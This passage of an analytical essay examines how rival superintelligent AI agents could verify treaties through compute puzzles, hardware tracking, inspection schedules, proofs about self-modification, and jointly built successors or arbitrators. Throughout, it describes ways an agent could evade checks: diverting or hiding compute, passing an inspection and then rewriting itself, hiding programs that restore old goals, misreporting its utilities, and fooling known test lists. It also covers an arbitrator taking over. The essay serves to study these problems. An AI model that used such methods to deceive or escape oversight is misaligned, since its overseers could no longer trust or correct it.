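The work has to be hard to do but easy to check. A could send B a random number and ask for a second number such that the hash of the two together begins with 40 zeros in binary. With a good hash function, the only known way to find such a number is trial and error, which takes about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. A can check an answer by computing one hash.

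If each unit can try a trillion numbers per second, 40 units will find about 36 answers per second, or 131,000 per hour. Luck will typically change the hourly total by only about 360. If B secretly diverts one unit, B will find about 3,300 fewer answers per hour, a drop far larger than luck would explain. A has to compute only about 36 hashes per second to supervise a system that computes 40 trillion per second.

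But this works only if A knows how much computing power each task needs. Suppose B finds a way to run the treaty program with 45 units instead of 60, and to solve the puzzles with 20 instead of 40. B then meets all of A's demands with 65 units and has 35 left for a secret program. B has an incentive to hide such discoveries, and a superintelligent agent is likely to make some. If B also owns 40 units that it never declared, A's calculation doesn't include them.

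Different tasks also use different parts of a computer. Hash puzzles keep a chip's arithmetic circuits busy but need little memory, so a secret program that mostly needs memory might run alongside them. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. In the time available, the first can do 100 operations of task X or 200 of task Y, and the second can do 200 of X or 100 of Y. B claims that the first server did 100 of X and the second did 100 of Y, but it actually swaps the tasks, gets 200 of each, and keeps half of the results secret. A can prevent this by requiring B to assign tasks efficiently, but A must then know what each server does well.

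The puzzles also waste 40 percent of B's computing power. It would be cheaper to switch the spare machines off and seal them, or to let B use them for work that A can check. Baker and colleagues take the second approach. In one version, inspectors measure how long B's chips ran and estimate how long the declared work should have taken. In another, they estimate the total number of operations from the electricity used.

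Both estimates are rough, because a chip may use from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its theoretical capacity, depending on the task and how well engineers have set it up. If A assumes that B's chips reach 50 percent and they actually reach 75 percent, B finishes the declared work in two thirds of the time and can use the remaining third for undeclared work. If A assumes 75 percent and an honest B reaches only 50 percent, a third of B's running time will look suspicious. A could avoid these false alarms by helping B become more efficient, but that would give technology to a rival.

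### Proposals for treaties between states

Most of the detailed research on these problems concerns AI treaties between states. In 2025, Harack and colleagues, from Oxford and other institutions, proposed a system that would let a state prove what its data centres had computed without revealing its secrets. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors from both sides check the hardware in each data centre, and sensors then watch for changes.
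2. Trusted devices on the network record hashes of the data that passes through and send the hashes to the other side.
3. The state later takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hashes, run tests for compliance, and release only the results.

The trusted devices can sit outside the AI chips, on the edge of a sealed enclosure that holds many chips, and check what goes in and out. A can then supervise chips it doesn't trust, as long as nothing can get around the devices. Sensors for power, heat and sound can provide further evidence, but they may also reveal secrets. For example, measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times per second can leak the data it is processing, so inspectors might receive only averages.

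Inspectors could also track new chips from the factory to their destination, to keep them from being diverted to secret data centres. They would need to recognise each chip. One simple method is to glue a patch of glitter to it and photograph the random pattern, which is hard to copy.

Harack and colleagues give these estimates of whether inspectors could verify different agreements:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
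|---|---|---|
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons are the hardest to verify because they move around, and armies don't want rivals to know where the weapons are or how they work. A disarmament treaty between A and B would have the same problem.

Harack and colleagues think developers could produce devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new security features inside the chips would take several years to become common. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful in the long run, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. That includes progress on basic tasks, such as using network traffic to check whether a data centre ran only the declared program. In April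 2026, Harack still expected a robust system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

These estimates are for treaties between states, whose large projects involve many people. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues recommend rely at least partly on those people: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and gathering intelligence. Hundreds of people typically work on a leading AI model, and any of them might reveal a violation. B may have no human staff, and copies of B that share its goals have no obvious reason to inform on it. A would have to rely mostly on the technical methods, which B would be better than any state at defeating. However, A could study far more data than human inspectors can. It could also send copies of itself to inspect B, and B would worry less about letting them in because it could erase their memories before they left.

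### Finding undeclared computers

A still has to look for computers that B never declared. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat finding computers as a separate goal from checking what known ones are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that this search is the first part of a treaty to fail as violations require less computing power.

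| Size in H100 chips | Power use | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A large water-cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. They conclude that if the owner actively hides a site, inspectors can't fully rule out its existence, even if it holds 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

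Sales records help but leave gaps. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Someone who had all of those could fit them in 10,000 ordinary-looking containers.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones because few companies can make them. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for the most advanced chips are infeasible today. But A and B each have their own factories and may know how to build others in ways nobody has tried. A would therefore have to inspect B's whole economy, including its mines, power plants and workshops.

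A program is also much easier to hide than the computer it runs on. If B's mind consists of a trillion one-byte weights, a complete copy fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The card uses no power and gives off no heat. The copy can't run until somebody puts the card into a computer, but A can't realistically search for every such card.

### Agents spread over many places

An agent's hardware is harder to count when it is spread across many sites than when it is all at one, even if the total is the same. Each site needs its own inspection, and B could move machines from sites A is about to visit to sites A has just left. A can guard against this by tagging every machine, inspecting all the sites at once, or leaving sensors behind, but all of these take more resources as the number of sites grows.

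Distance makes this worse if the agents have spread beyond one planet. If a site is four light years away, A has to wait at least eight years for the answer to a challenge. A can't run checks every few seconds or make surprise visits from that far away. If B started building hidden machines there just after the challenge arrived and doubled their number every year, it would have 16 times as many by the time A received the reply. There is also much more space to search, since a region with a radius of ten light years has 1,000 times the volume of a region with a radius of one.

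Telescopes could help A detect B's machines, because working computers turn the energy they use into heat, and a large industry would be hard to hide completely. But A would see only what B was doing years ago, and small or inactive machines might never show up. A could station a copy of itself at each distant site to check B's machines. It would then need to be sure that the reports came from its own copy, and not from one of B's machines that had replaced the copy and taken its signing key.

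## Changes made after the inspection

Suppose A has confirmed that the program it inspected runs B's factories. This evidence covers only the moment of the inspection, and B could pass honestly and then rewrite itself the next day.

### The gap between checking and acting

Computer security specialists call this kind of weakness "time of check to time of use". In the textbook case, a program that can write to any file on the system checks that an ordinary user may change a particular file, then opens it and writes to it. Between the two steps, an attacker can replace the file with a link to the system's password list. The check was correct when it was made, but the program then overwrites the password list, which it never checked. Programmers prevent this by combining the check and the action into one step that nothing can interrupt.

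A treaty that lasts for years can't be one step. During that time, B could change in at least four ways:

- B could edit its own code.
- B could leave its code alone, build a successor and put the successor in charge.
- B could learn. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, points out that new facts and habits might shift an AI's goals if those goals aren't cleanly separate from the rest of its mind. Human goals don't seem to be.
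- Something B set up before the inspection could change it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a hidden program that restores an agent's old goals after some time. By then B might not want this, or even remember arranging it, so asking about its intentions wouldn't reveal the trap.

Inspection also takes time. If A needs a day to check B's code and B rewrites itself every hour, B will have changed 24 times by the time A finishes. Gumbau Mezquita calls this period the uncertified window and shows that it always exists if B keeps working while waiting for the verdict. B can avoid it only by pausing after each change until A has checked it.

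### Whether a property survives the next change

A would prefer to know in advance that B's next change will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that, under fairly mild conditions on the rule, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same after the change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

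Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that even if A knows B is safe today, no algorithm can tell whether B will be safe after its next change. This stronger claim doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, the rule makes every safe program unsafe, so A could always predict the result.

The stronger conclusion still holds for agents that can choose any successor. Suppose B's program keeps the treaty today and hands control to some program *P* at midnight. After that, B will keep the treaty only if *P* does. Since *P* could be any program, a test that always correctly predicted whether B would keep the treaty would contradict Rice's theorem.

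As with a fixed program, these results rule out a method that works in every case, but A can insist on a case that is easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts two solutions. B could limit itself to a short list of permitted changes, such as updating a table of steel prices but not the rules that use it. Or B could stop after each change until A has inspected the new version. B loses some chances to improve under the first option and working time under the second.

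### Requiring a proof with every change

A could instead allow any change that comes with a proof that B will still keep the treaty. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares requiring such proofs with judging each change by its measurable features. The total risk of accepting a bad change should stay finite over an endless series of changes, and the system should never stop accepting good ones.

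Judging changes by their features is difficult because good and bad changes often look alike. Suppose A scores each change, the scores of bad changes follow a bell curve, and good changes score one standard deviation higher on average. To accept no more than one in a million bad changes, A has to set the pass mark 4.75 standard deviations above the average bad change. Only about 87 in a million good changes score that high. In the same comparison, a gate that checks proofs accepts about 500,000 in a million good changes and no bad ones.

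Scrivens proves that a gate of the first kind can't meet both requirements if the permitted risk falls as a power of the number of changes *n*, such as 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. The theorem doesn't cover some schedules where the risk falls more slowly, but even with those, the gate accepts far fewer good changes than a proof-checking gate would.

The proofs can be simple. Suppose a network has a safety margin *m*, and changing its weights by a distance *d* changes its behaviour by at most *L* × *d*. Any change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. Scrivens tried this method on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable numbers. It accepted 35 percent of safe changes and no unsafe ones, but relied on an estimate of *L*. With a proven value, it worked only up to 17,408 adjustable numbers. The method also covers only small changes from a version of B that A has already checked, so it would reject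 a complete redesign of B.

Current agents that edit their own code usually rely on tests instead. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that such systems favour the edits that score best on programming benchmarks, and that these scores can be a poor guide to how well an agent will keep improving itself. Similarly, A may learn little about B's descendants from testing B's present version.

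### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Proofs about a change are harder to find when the new version will make its own decisions in situations nobody has foreseen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that an agent can have this difficulty even with a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. B acts only if it can prove, in some proof system *T*, that the action keeps the treaty.
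2. B wants to build a successor, B2, that follows the same rule but thinks faster.
3. Before switching B2 on, B has to prove that everything B2 does will keep the treaty. B can't predict B2's actions, but it knows that B2 will have a proof in *T* for each one.
4. B therefore needs to prove, for every action B2 might take, "if *T* proves that this action keeps the treaty, then it does".
5. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this sentence only for actions that it can already prove safe. B would have to do B2's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building B2.

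B could give B2 a weaker proof system that *T* can prove sound. But B2 would have to give its own successor a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last.

A has the same problem when it inspects B. Even if A can see that B acts only on proofs in *T*, it can't conclude from *T* alone that B will keep the treaty. For A and B to trust each other, each would need stronger axioms than the other's, which is impossible because two consistent systems of this kind can't each prove the other sound. Two DUPOCs avoid the problem because each needs a proof about only one particular move.

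The obstacle matters most to agents that accept only proofs. Mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic although it can't prove its own consistency, and A could similarly assume that *T* is sound. There are also partial solutions within logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify switching on the next, and none falls below a chosen level of proving power. It adds that the problem is easier if the successor may only think, not act, or if the agent may rewrite only certain parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two that stay consistent.

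*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces proof with probabilities, which a *logical inductor* assigns to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The inductor works like a market in shares that pay $1 if a statement is provable, with the probabilities as prices. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a computable pattern reliably picks out true statements, a trader could profit from it, so the prices must reflect the pattern, often long before the proofs are found.

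Such a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction. If it learns that its future self will give a statement a probability above 95 percent, it will give the statement at least roughly 95 percent now, even if it had thought the statement unlikely. The exception is a statement such as "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 50 percent", where a reasoner that knew the future probability exactly could do better than its future self. The theorem therefore assumes that the reasoner knows this probability only approximately.

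But a treaty needs more than this. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, warns that the inductor wastes resources and doesn't make decisions. The inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so it could still be wrong when A disarms. We can also infer little from self-trust about trusting somebody else's reasoning. The mentor page *Abram Demski*, from the research training programme MATS, lists the research question of when one inductor should trust another.

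### Goals that an agent would protect

A may not need to predict B's changes if B wants to stay the same. An agent that wants to build telescopes will judge a proposed change of goal by how many telescopes would result, and will usually reject it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems about three kinds of agent.

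| How the agent judges a change to itself | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the goals it will have afterwards | Gives itself goals that any outcome satisfies |
| By its current goals, ignoring how the change will affect its later actions | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| By its current goals, taking those effects into account | Makes only harmless changes |

In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its own reward to the maximum forever. An agent of the first kind would use the bug, but an agent of the third kind wouldn't, because its future self would then stop trying to win at chess.

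If B is of the third kind and really wants the treaty to succeed, it will protect that goal for its own reasons. A then gets some assurance about the future without any restriction on B's code. But if B wants something else and agreed to the treaty only for gain, B's tendency to protect its goals works against A. Once A has disarmed and B has nothing more to gain from the treaty, the restriction is an obstacle to B's goal, and B has a reason to remove it.

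The theorem about harmless changes also assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to a change in the agent's goals. This assumption fails if A can inspect B's goals, because A will treat B differently after they change.

### Changing goals to become a better partner

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may want to alter its own goals when others can see them. Three conditions usually have to hold: the agent expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can observe its goals at least partly.

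In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, B could give itself a new goal that makes breaking the treaty as bad as losing 3 points. Betraying a cooperative A would then be worth 5 − 3 = 2 to B, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. If A sees the change and cooperates in return, B gets 3 instead of 1, so it does better even by its old goals. B also wouldn't want to undo the change later, because it would judge that choice by its new goals, under which betraying A would still be as bad as losing 3 points.

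However, B would serve its old goals even better if A believed in the change but it wasn't real. B could therefore hide a program that will later restore its old goals, and then really change them. A would have to search for this program, possibly through everything B owns. The changed B would also want the program found, because it no longer wants its old goals back. Miller and colleagues expect agents that have changed their goals to spend resources guarding against their own past plans.

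Even a sincere change of goals may not survive later bargains. In one example, an AI that wants only paperclips allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both change their goals to give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. A third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect the three of them to make so many thumbtacks together that losing every paperclip is worth it. The first AI has gone from loving paperclips to hating them through two voluntary changes.

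To prevent this, an agent could allow further changes only if they also serve its original goals. But the agent could then use those goals to reject changes, and a partner may worry that it will find a way to erase the new goals. A would prefer a clause that protects the treaty from later bargains.

Whether B makes such a change may depend on how it reasons about decisions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an agent facing blackmailers who use its original source code to predict what it will do. The agent could rewrite itself to refuse all their demands. If it follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an action will cause, it sees no benefit in doing so, because the rewrite can't affect a prediction based on the old code. An agent that reasoned this way would change its goals to pass a future inspection, but not to influence a partner who relied on an old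 copy of its code.

### Freezing the part that acts

If A can't rely on B's goals, A can require that the part of B that carries out the treaty never changes. B gives control of its weapons to a small treaty program that can't learn and is stored in memory nobody can rewrite. The rest of B's mind can keep changing. This arrangement fits Gumbau Mezquita's result, since an old inspection remains valid for a program whose behaviour has stopped changing.

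Ageing hardware can still corrupt a frozen program, but keeping several copies mostly solves this. If each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and a vote of five about once in 100,000. Forethought describes more efficient codes and suggests keeping copies in many places so that no local disaster can destroy them all. Together these methods could preserve a goal for millions of years, though a fault that hits every copy would defeat them.

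Error correction keeps stored data unchanged, but it can't prevent a program from changing its goals as it learns. If the treaty requires judgement, Forethought suggests starting a fresh copy of the original program for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and then vote, which would reduce the influence of any one presentation. Less informed copies could also check whether the goals of more experienced ones have drifted.

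These methods suit an institution that wants to stay the same and has no serious rivals. B might welcome drift in its own favour, so A should help run the vote. The methods also take time, and Forethought accepts that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with acting competently.

A frozen program also becomes outdated. If B invents a weapon that the treaty program doesn't recognise, the program will let B build it. The parties could require that both of them inspect and sign a new version before it replaces the old one. But either side could then block a change that the other needs.

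### How often to inspect

Anything that isn't frozen needs repeated inspections. How often depends mainly on how long B needs to turn a secret change into a decisive advantage. Suppose this takes *D* days, and A needs *R* days to respond once it finds out. A then has *D* − *R* days in which an inspection can still help. If each inspection finds the change with probability *q*, and the chances are independent, *k* inspections all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. B gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if A catches it, so cheating doesn't pay when

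(1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *G* < (1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>) × *L*.

If *G* is 1,000 points and *L* is 50, B's chance of escaping must be below 1 in 21. If each inspection is 50 percent reliable, B's chance is 1 in 16 after four inspections and 1 in 32 after five, so A needs five. If each is 90 percent reliable, A needs two. The table assumes that A needs ten days to respond.

| Days B needs to exploit the change | Interval if inspections are 50% reliable | Interval if inspections are 90% reliable |
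|---|---|---|
| 90 | 16 days | 40 days |
| 20 | 2 days | 5 days |
| 11 | 4.8 hours | 12 hours |
| 10 or fewer | No interval is short enough | No interval is short enough |

The time B needs matters more here than the quality of the inspections. A could gain time by keeping factories and weapons far apart, or by responding faster. If B can win within ten days, A has to prevent the change.

A fixed timetable works only if the change leaves traces. Otherwise B could break the treaty for 15 days and restore the inspected program just before A arrives. Surprise visits prevent this, but because their timing is random, the gap between them is sometimes long. To deter B equally well in the 90-day case with 50 percent reliability, A would have to visit every 13 days on average.

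The calculation also assumes that one inspection can succeed where another failed. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs that defeats a growing list of tests. At each stage, the program behaves correctly on every input on the list and misbehaves on all others, so it passes every inspection while remaining unsafe. B could use this method if it knew A's tests in advance, so A should at least keep them secret and vary them.

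### What standing still costs

Restrictions on change put an agent at a disadvantage if other agents keep improving. Suppose rivals outside the treaty double their capabilities ten times while it is in force, and B's progress is proportional to the time it spends improving or the share of improvements it can accept.

| What B gives up | B's doublings | Rivals' lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to its mind | 0 | 1,024 times |
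| Two thirds of its improvements, for lack of a proof | 3.3 | About 100 times |
| One day in every two, paused for inspection | 5 | 32 times |
| One day in every 16, paused for inspection | 9.4 | 1.5 times |
| Changes to the treaty program only | 10 | None |

If A and B both freeze completely, neither can overtake the other, which removes one of Fearon's causes of war. But any power outside the treaty could soon defeat them both. A complete freeze is therefore practical only if every serious rival joins. Each member could then gain a great deal by secretly improving while the others stayed frozen.

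Miller and colleagues describe what might happen if many equally advanced AIs compete for the resources they need to survive. An AI that gives slightly more weight to being a good partner attracts better allies, so the others have to match it. Unless they agree on a limit, this continues until they have nearly the same goals and little remains of what each originally wanted. The survivors may be trustworthy, but they have lost most of what they hoped to gain from cooperating.

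Freezing only the treaty program lets B keep up with its rivals, but B becomes steadily more capable than the program that restrains it. After ten doublings, B may be able to find inputs that fool the program or forms of attack it doesn't cover. A and B would have to agree on a stronger version well before then, and inspect it as carefully as the first.

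## Building a joint successor instead of inspecting existing agents

Even if the treaty program is frozen, A is still dealing with an agent that B built alone. A and B could instead build a new agent together, give it everything they own and let it carry out their agreement. Dai proposed this merger in 2008, expecting a new agent to be easier to check than an existing one.

A merger would change all four things that A has to know before disarming. A would help choose the successor's code and build the machine that runs it. B would have little left to run anything else on. Only the successor would have to stay the same, because changes in B matter much less once B has no factories or weapons.

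A merger might go as follows:

1. A and B bargain over a goal that combines their own.
2. They design an agent to pursue that goal.
3. They build it at a site that both can watch.
4. They transfer their factories, weapons and computers to it in stages.
5. They shut down, or carry on with too little power to matter.

### Combining two goals

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more an agent wants that outcome. If A's function is *U*<sub>A</sub> and B's is *U*<sub>B</sub>, the successor could choose whatever maximises

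*w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *w* is the weight on A's goal, between 0 and 1. Suppose it has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Value to A | Value to B | Weighted sum, *w* = 0.5 | Weighted sum, *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 72 |
| Even | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Favours B | 30 | 90 | 60 | 48 |

With equal weights, the successor chooses the even plan. Once *w* rises above about 0.58, it chooses the plan that favours A.

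The weights depend on what each side could get without a merger. If war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B on average, A will refuse the plan that favours B, so *w* has to be at least 0.42. If a new weapon makes war worth 70 to A, A will also refuse the even plan, so *w* has to be at least 0.58. Both sides therefore have a reason to arm before they bargain, even if they never expect to fight. They would do better to forecast how the arms race would end and settle on that basis.

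Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates how much two powers could gain by settling early. Each has 10 units of resources, but without a deal one will end up with 10,000 and the other with 1. If each values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, an even chance of winning is worth the same as 100 guaranteed units, while an equal split gives each 5,000. The gain shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win, and a side with more than about a 92 percent chance would refuse an equal split. The best time to merge may therefore come before anyone has properly tested the methods for checking a successor.

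A doesn't need to find out what B really wants, because the successor will pursue whatever goal B puts into the formula, and B would lose by describing a completely different one. B could still gain from smaller lies. In the example where war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, B could claim that the plan favouring A is worth only 15 to it. A would then have to offer the even plan.

### Where fixed weights fail

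Some goals are all or nothing. Suppose A wants at least 60 percent of an asteroid belt for telescopes, B wants at least 60 percent for computers, and neither values a smaller share. A successor that weighted both goals equally would pursue whichever was even slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other. The side that expected to lose would not agree to build it.

A lottery with odds that reflect each side's bargaining power would solve the problem. Powell objected that the loser of a lottery has no reason to respect the result. But the successor could hold the draw after it has received everything, when the loser can no longer resist.

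Fixed weights can also fail if A and B disagree about the facts. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports a fixed weighted sum for parties with the same beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this result doesn't hold for parties with different beliefs. In the paper's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30.

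If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, but no fixed weighting of their goals will make the robot carry it out. Dai had suggested averaging the two sides' beliefs as well as their goals, but a robot that did this with equal weights would also split the cake.

The successor should instead multiply the weight on each side's goal by the probability that side had assigned to what the successor observes. If A wins ten independent bets like the one about the cake, its goal will outweigh B's by about 3.5 billion to one. B would still agree to this rule in advance, because it expects to win the bets.

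Shifting weights create a new opportunity for sabotage, since anyone who controls what the successor sees can influence whose goal it pursues. A and B could reduce this risk by sharing their evidence before they merge, because fixed weights are enough if they agree on the facts.

### Whether construction is easier to check

The formula also assumes that A and B can write their goals down. If they are neural networks, they might isolate the parts that evaluate outcomes and have the successor average the results. This may be impossible if those parts are too entangled with the rest of the network. A and B could still negotiate a compromise and train the successor to pursue it. All of these approaches would probably be easier for agents with simple goals.

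The builders of an agent don't automatically know what it wants. Today's AI companies control the training of their models and still can't reliably read the models' goals from the weights. If A and B train a large network together, they may end up with a third agent that neither of them understands. The forum post *Freeing Thucydides*, which describes itself as speculative, accepts that someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor and that every method of verification needs verifying too. On this view, building a joint successor only moves the verification problem to a new agent.

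But the new problem is easier in that A and B can keep rejecting designs until they find one that both can check, whereas A has to reach a verdict on whatever program B happens to be when it inspects B. The undecidability theorems allow this kind of search. A and B can also choose the random numbers together and keep a full record of the training, which removes some of the ways to hide a flaw in a network. Dai's claim is therefore most convincing for an agent that they design to be readable and much less so for one that they simply train, though nobody has tested it for either.

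*Freeing Thucydides* adds that the parties don't need perfect verification, only enough to make the deal better than the alternative. On Forethought's numbers, the confidence required could be low. Suppose a sound successor gives A 5,000 units and a sabotaged one leaves it with 1. If A is 95 percent sure that the successor is sound, the merger is worth as much to A as a guaranteed 3,300 units or so, compared with 100 for the fight. A should prefer the merger as long as it is at least 55 percent sure. It would need to be much surer if it could get most of that benefit from an ordinary treaty.

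### Unequal builders and compromised sites

If B is more capable than A, B might hide a flaw in the design that A can't find. One remedy is for A to write the design and B to review it. B would probably notice any trick by A, and it could add improvements as long as it supplied proofs that A can check. The successor might then be less capable than one that B designed freely, which would matter if A and B have strong rivals outside the merger.

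B could also tamper with the machines at the building site, or with the tools that make them. Both sides should bring their own instruments and make the critical parts together. They could also build 20 copies of the finished computer, choose one at random to use, and take the other 19 apart. If B had altered one copy, they would have only a 5 percent chance of using it. This works only if A can recognise the alteration. If A and B are light years apart, they must first send trusted copies of themselves to a shared site.

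Building the hardware for a joint successor may take longer than negotiating the deal it enforces. In the fictional scenario of AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three rival AIs agree to divide space, with 50 percent for one and 25 percent for each of the others. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and have to hope that undeclared computers make up less than 5 percent of the total. Even then, the AIs are not entirely confident that Consensus-1 has the goals they agreed on.

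### Handing over the assets

Even if the successor is sound and A transfers its factories first, B could keep its own factories and still benefit from a successor that gives weight to B's goal. If the two sides take turns transferring 1 percent of their assets, whoever goes first risks only 1 percent at a time. But some assets can't be divided, such as a single decisive weapon or a favour that a third party owes A.

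A and B can remove most of this risk by giving the successor a fallback rule. If only one of them transfers its assets, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have, so neither loses anything by transferring first. The successor pursues the combined goal only if both transfer.

The fallback rule works only if the successor can tell whether B has handed over everything, so it doesn't remove the problem of hidden assets. But a merger makes small hidden reserves less dangerous than they would be under a disarmament treaty. Suppose A and B have 100 units of military power each, and B hides 10. Those 10 units might defeat A if it had disarmed under a treaty, but after a merger they would face a successor with 190.

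Hiding assets could also weaken B's bargaining position. If the weights follow what each side contributes, holding back 10 units lowers B's weight from 50 percent to about 47 percent. B can't easily exaggerate its strength, because it has to hand over every weapon it claims to have. The main danger is a hidden weapon that could destroy the successor in one strike, or a hidden copy of B that knows of a flaw in the successor.

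Shutting down the original agents raises a similar problem, since each would like the other to shut down first. It may be safer to let both keep running without significant assets while the successor outgrows them.

### An arbitrator that only checks promises

A and B could stay independent and build only an arbitrator, the system mentioned earlier that would report whether each agent will keep its promises but would not punish anyone. If several agents of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it. Even a far more capable system might be unable to read an agent's intentions from its weights, so the arbitrator would probably also have to study the agent's origins, past conduct and small inconsistencies in behaviour.

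Keeping the arbitrator ahead of its clients could take a great deal of resources. In the game from the first section, a treaty gives each side 2 extra points, so an arbitrator is worth at most 4 points to two agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if every pair could make a treaty of the same value, an arbitrator would be worth up to 180 points to the group. An arbitrator is therefore more practical in a world with many powers. It might also be needed only temporarily, if the most valuable agreements come early and last without further checks.

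The arbitrator's builders should make it refuse to certify threats, because a blackmailer could otherwise use it to prove that a threat was serious. They also need to prevent it from taking over, since it would be more capable than any of them and would know all their weaknesses. They could deny it factories and weapons and let it output only a short verdict on each promise. But a dishonest arbitrator could still do great damage by approving a traitor, so its builders would have to check it almost as carefully as they would check a successor.

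### Whether a merger leaves more than one power

If merging is attractive to A and B, their successor has the same reasons to merge with other agents. This is why Dai thought a society of AIs might end up as a singleton.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, and a trusted third party could check that each member had done so. Groups could combine in the same way until only two were left, with no third party to check them. Dai thought the process might stop there, leaving the two most powerful groups in the world separate. A joint successor doesn't need a third party, because both sides watch it being built.

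A full merger therefore prevents war between A and B by ending their existence as separate powers. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, warns that this makes a whole civilisation depend on one power. If one of several states adopts a ruinous system, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or give it a better example to follow. A bad singleton has no rivals to do this. An inspector who misjudges a treaty partner may get another chance to discover the mistake, but A and B may be unable to correct a mistake about a successor that already controls everything.

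A and B could give the successor a narrower task, such as holding all the weapons and enforcing the treaty, and keep everything else for themselves. This might still create a singleton, which by Bostrom's definition must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton doesn't have to interfere in daily life. It might contain many independent agents with different goals and do little more than guarantee their security. An enforcer that can defeat A and B together already has much of this power. Consensus-1 also divides up territory, and a reader commenting on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* described it as ruling the Earth.

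A narrow task may also expand. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will lead to larger ones, because once the parties find a deal they all accept, they would rather give up military power permanently than leave the balance of power open to challenge. Competition between cultures and ideas might continue if the parties wanted it to.

To keep the world multipolar, A and B must keep enough power to replace the enforcer if they both agree to. Forethought suggests that deals could expire after a set time or cover only certain resources. But if A and B keep enough weapons to overrule the enforcer, they may also have enough to attack each other, so they would still need to inspect each other's weapons.

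A and B could instead rebuild themselves separately, each under the other's supervision. Each would keep its own goals but contain a treaty program that the other had watched being built. They could then make conditional commitments like those in program games. Whichever rebuilt itself first would have to wait for the other to finish before committing to anything. This approach loses some of the advantages of a merger, because both sides keep their assets and have to make sure that no older version is still in control.

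Forethought also describes how two powers could manage without a new agent, by growing at the same rate and retaliating against small violations. Each must be able to see what the other has, care enough about the future, and be unable to win with a single betrayal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union served a similar purpose by limiting defences, so that neither side could safely attack the other. But such a balance could be fragile if one side might suddenly discover a decisive technology.

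### Agents that humans can correct

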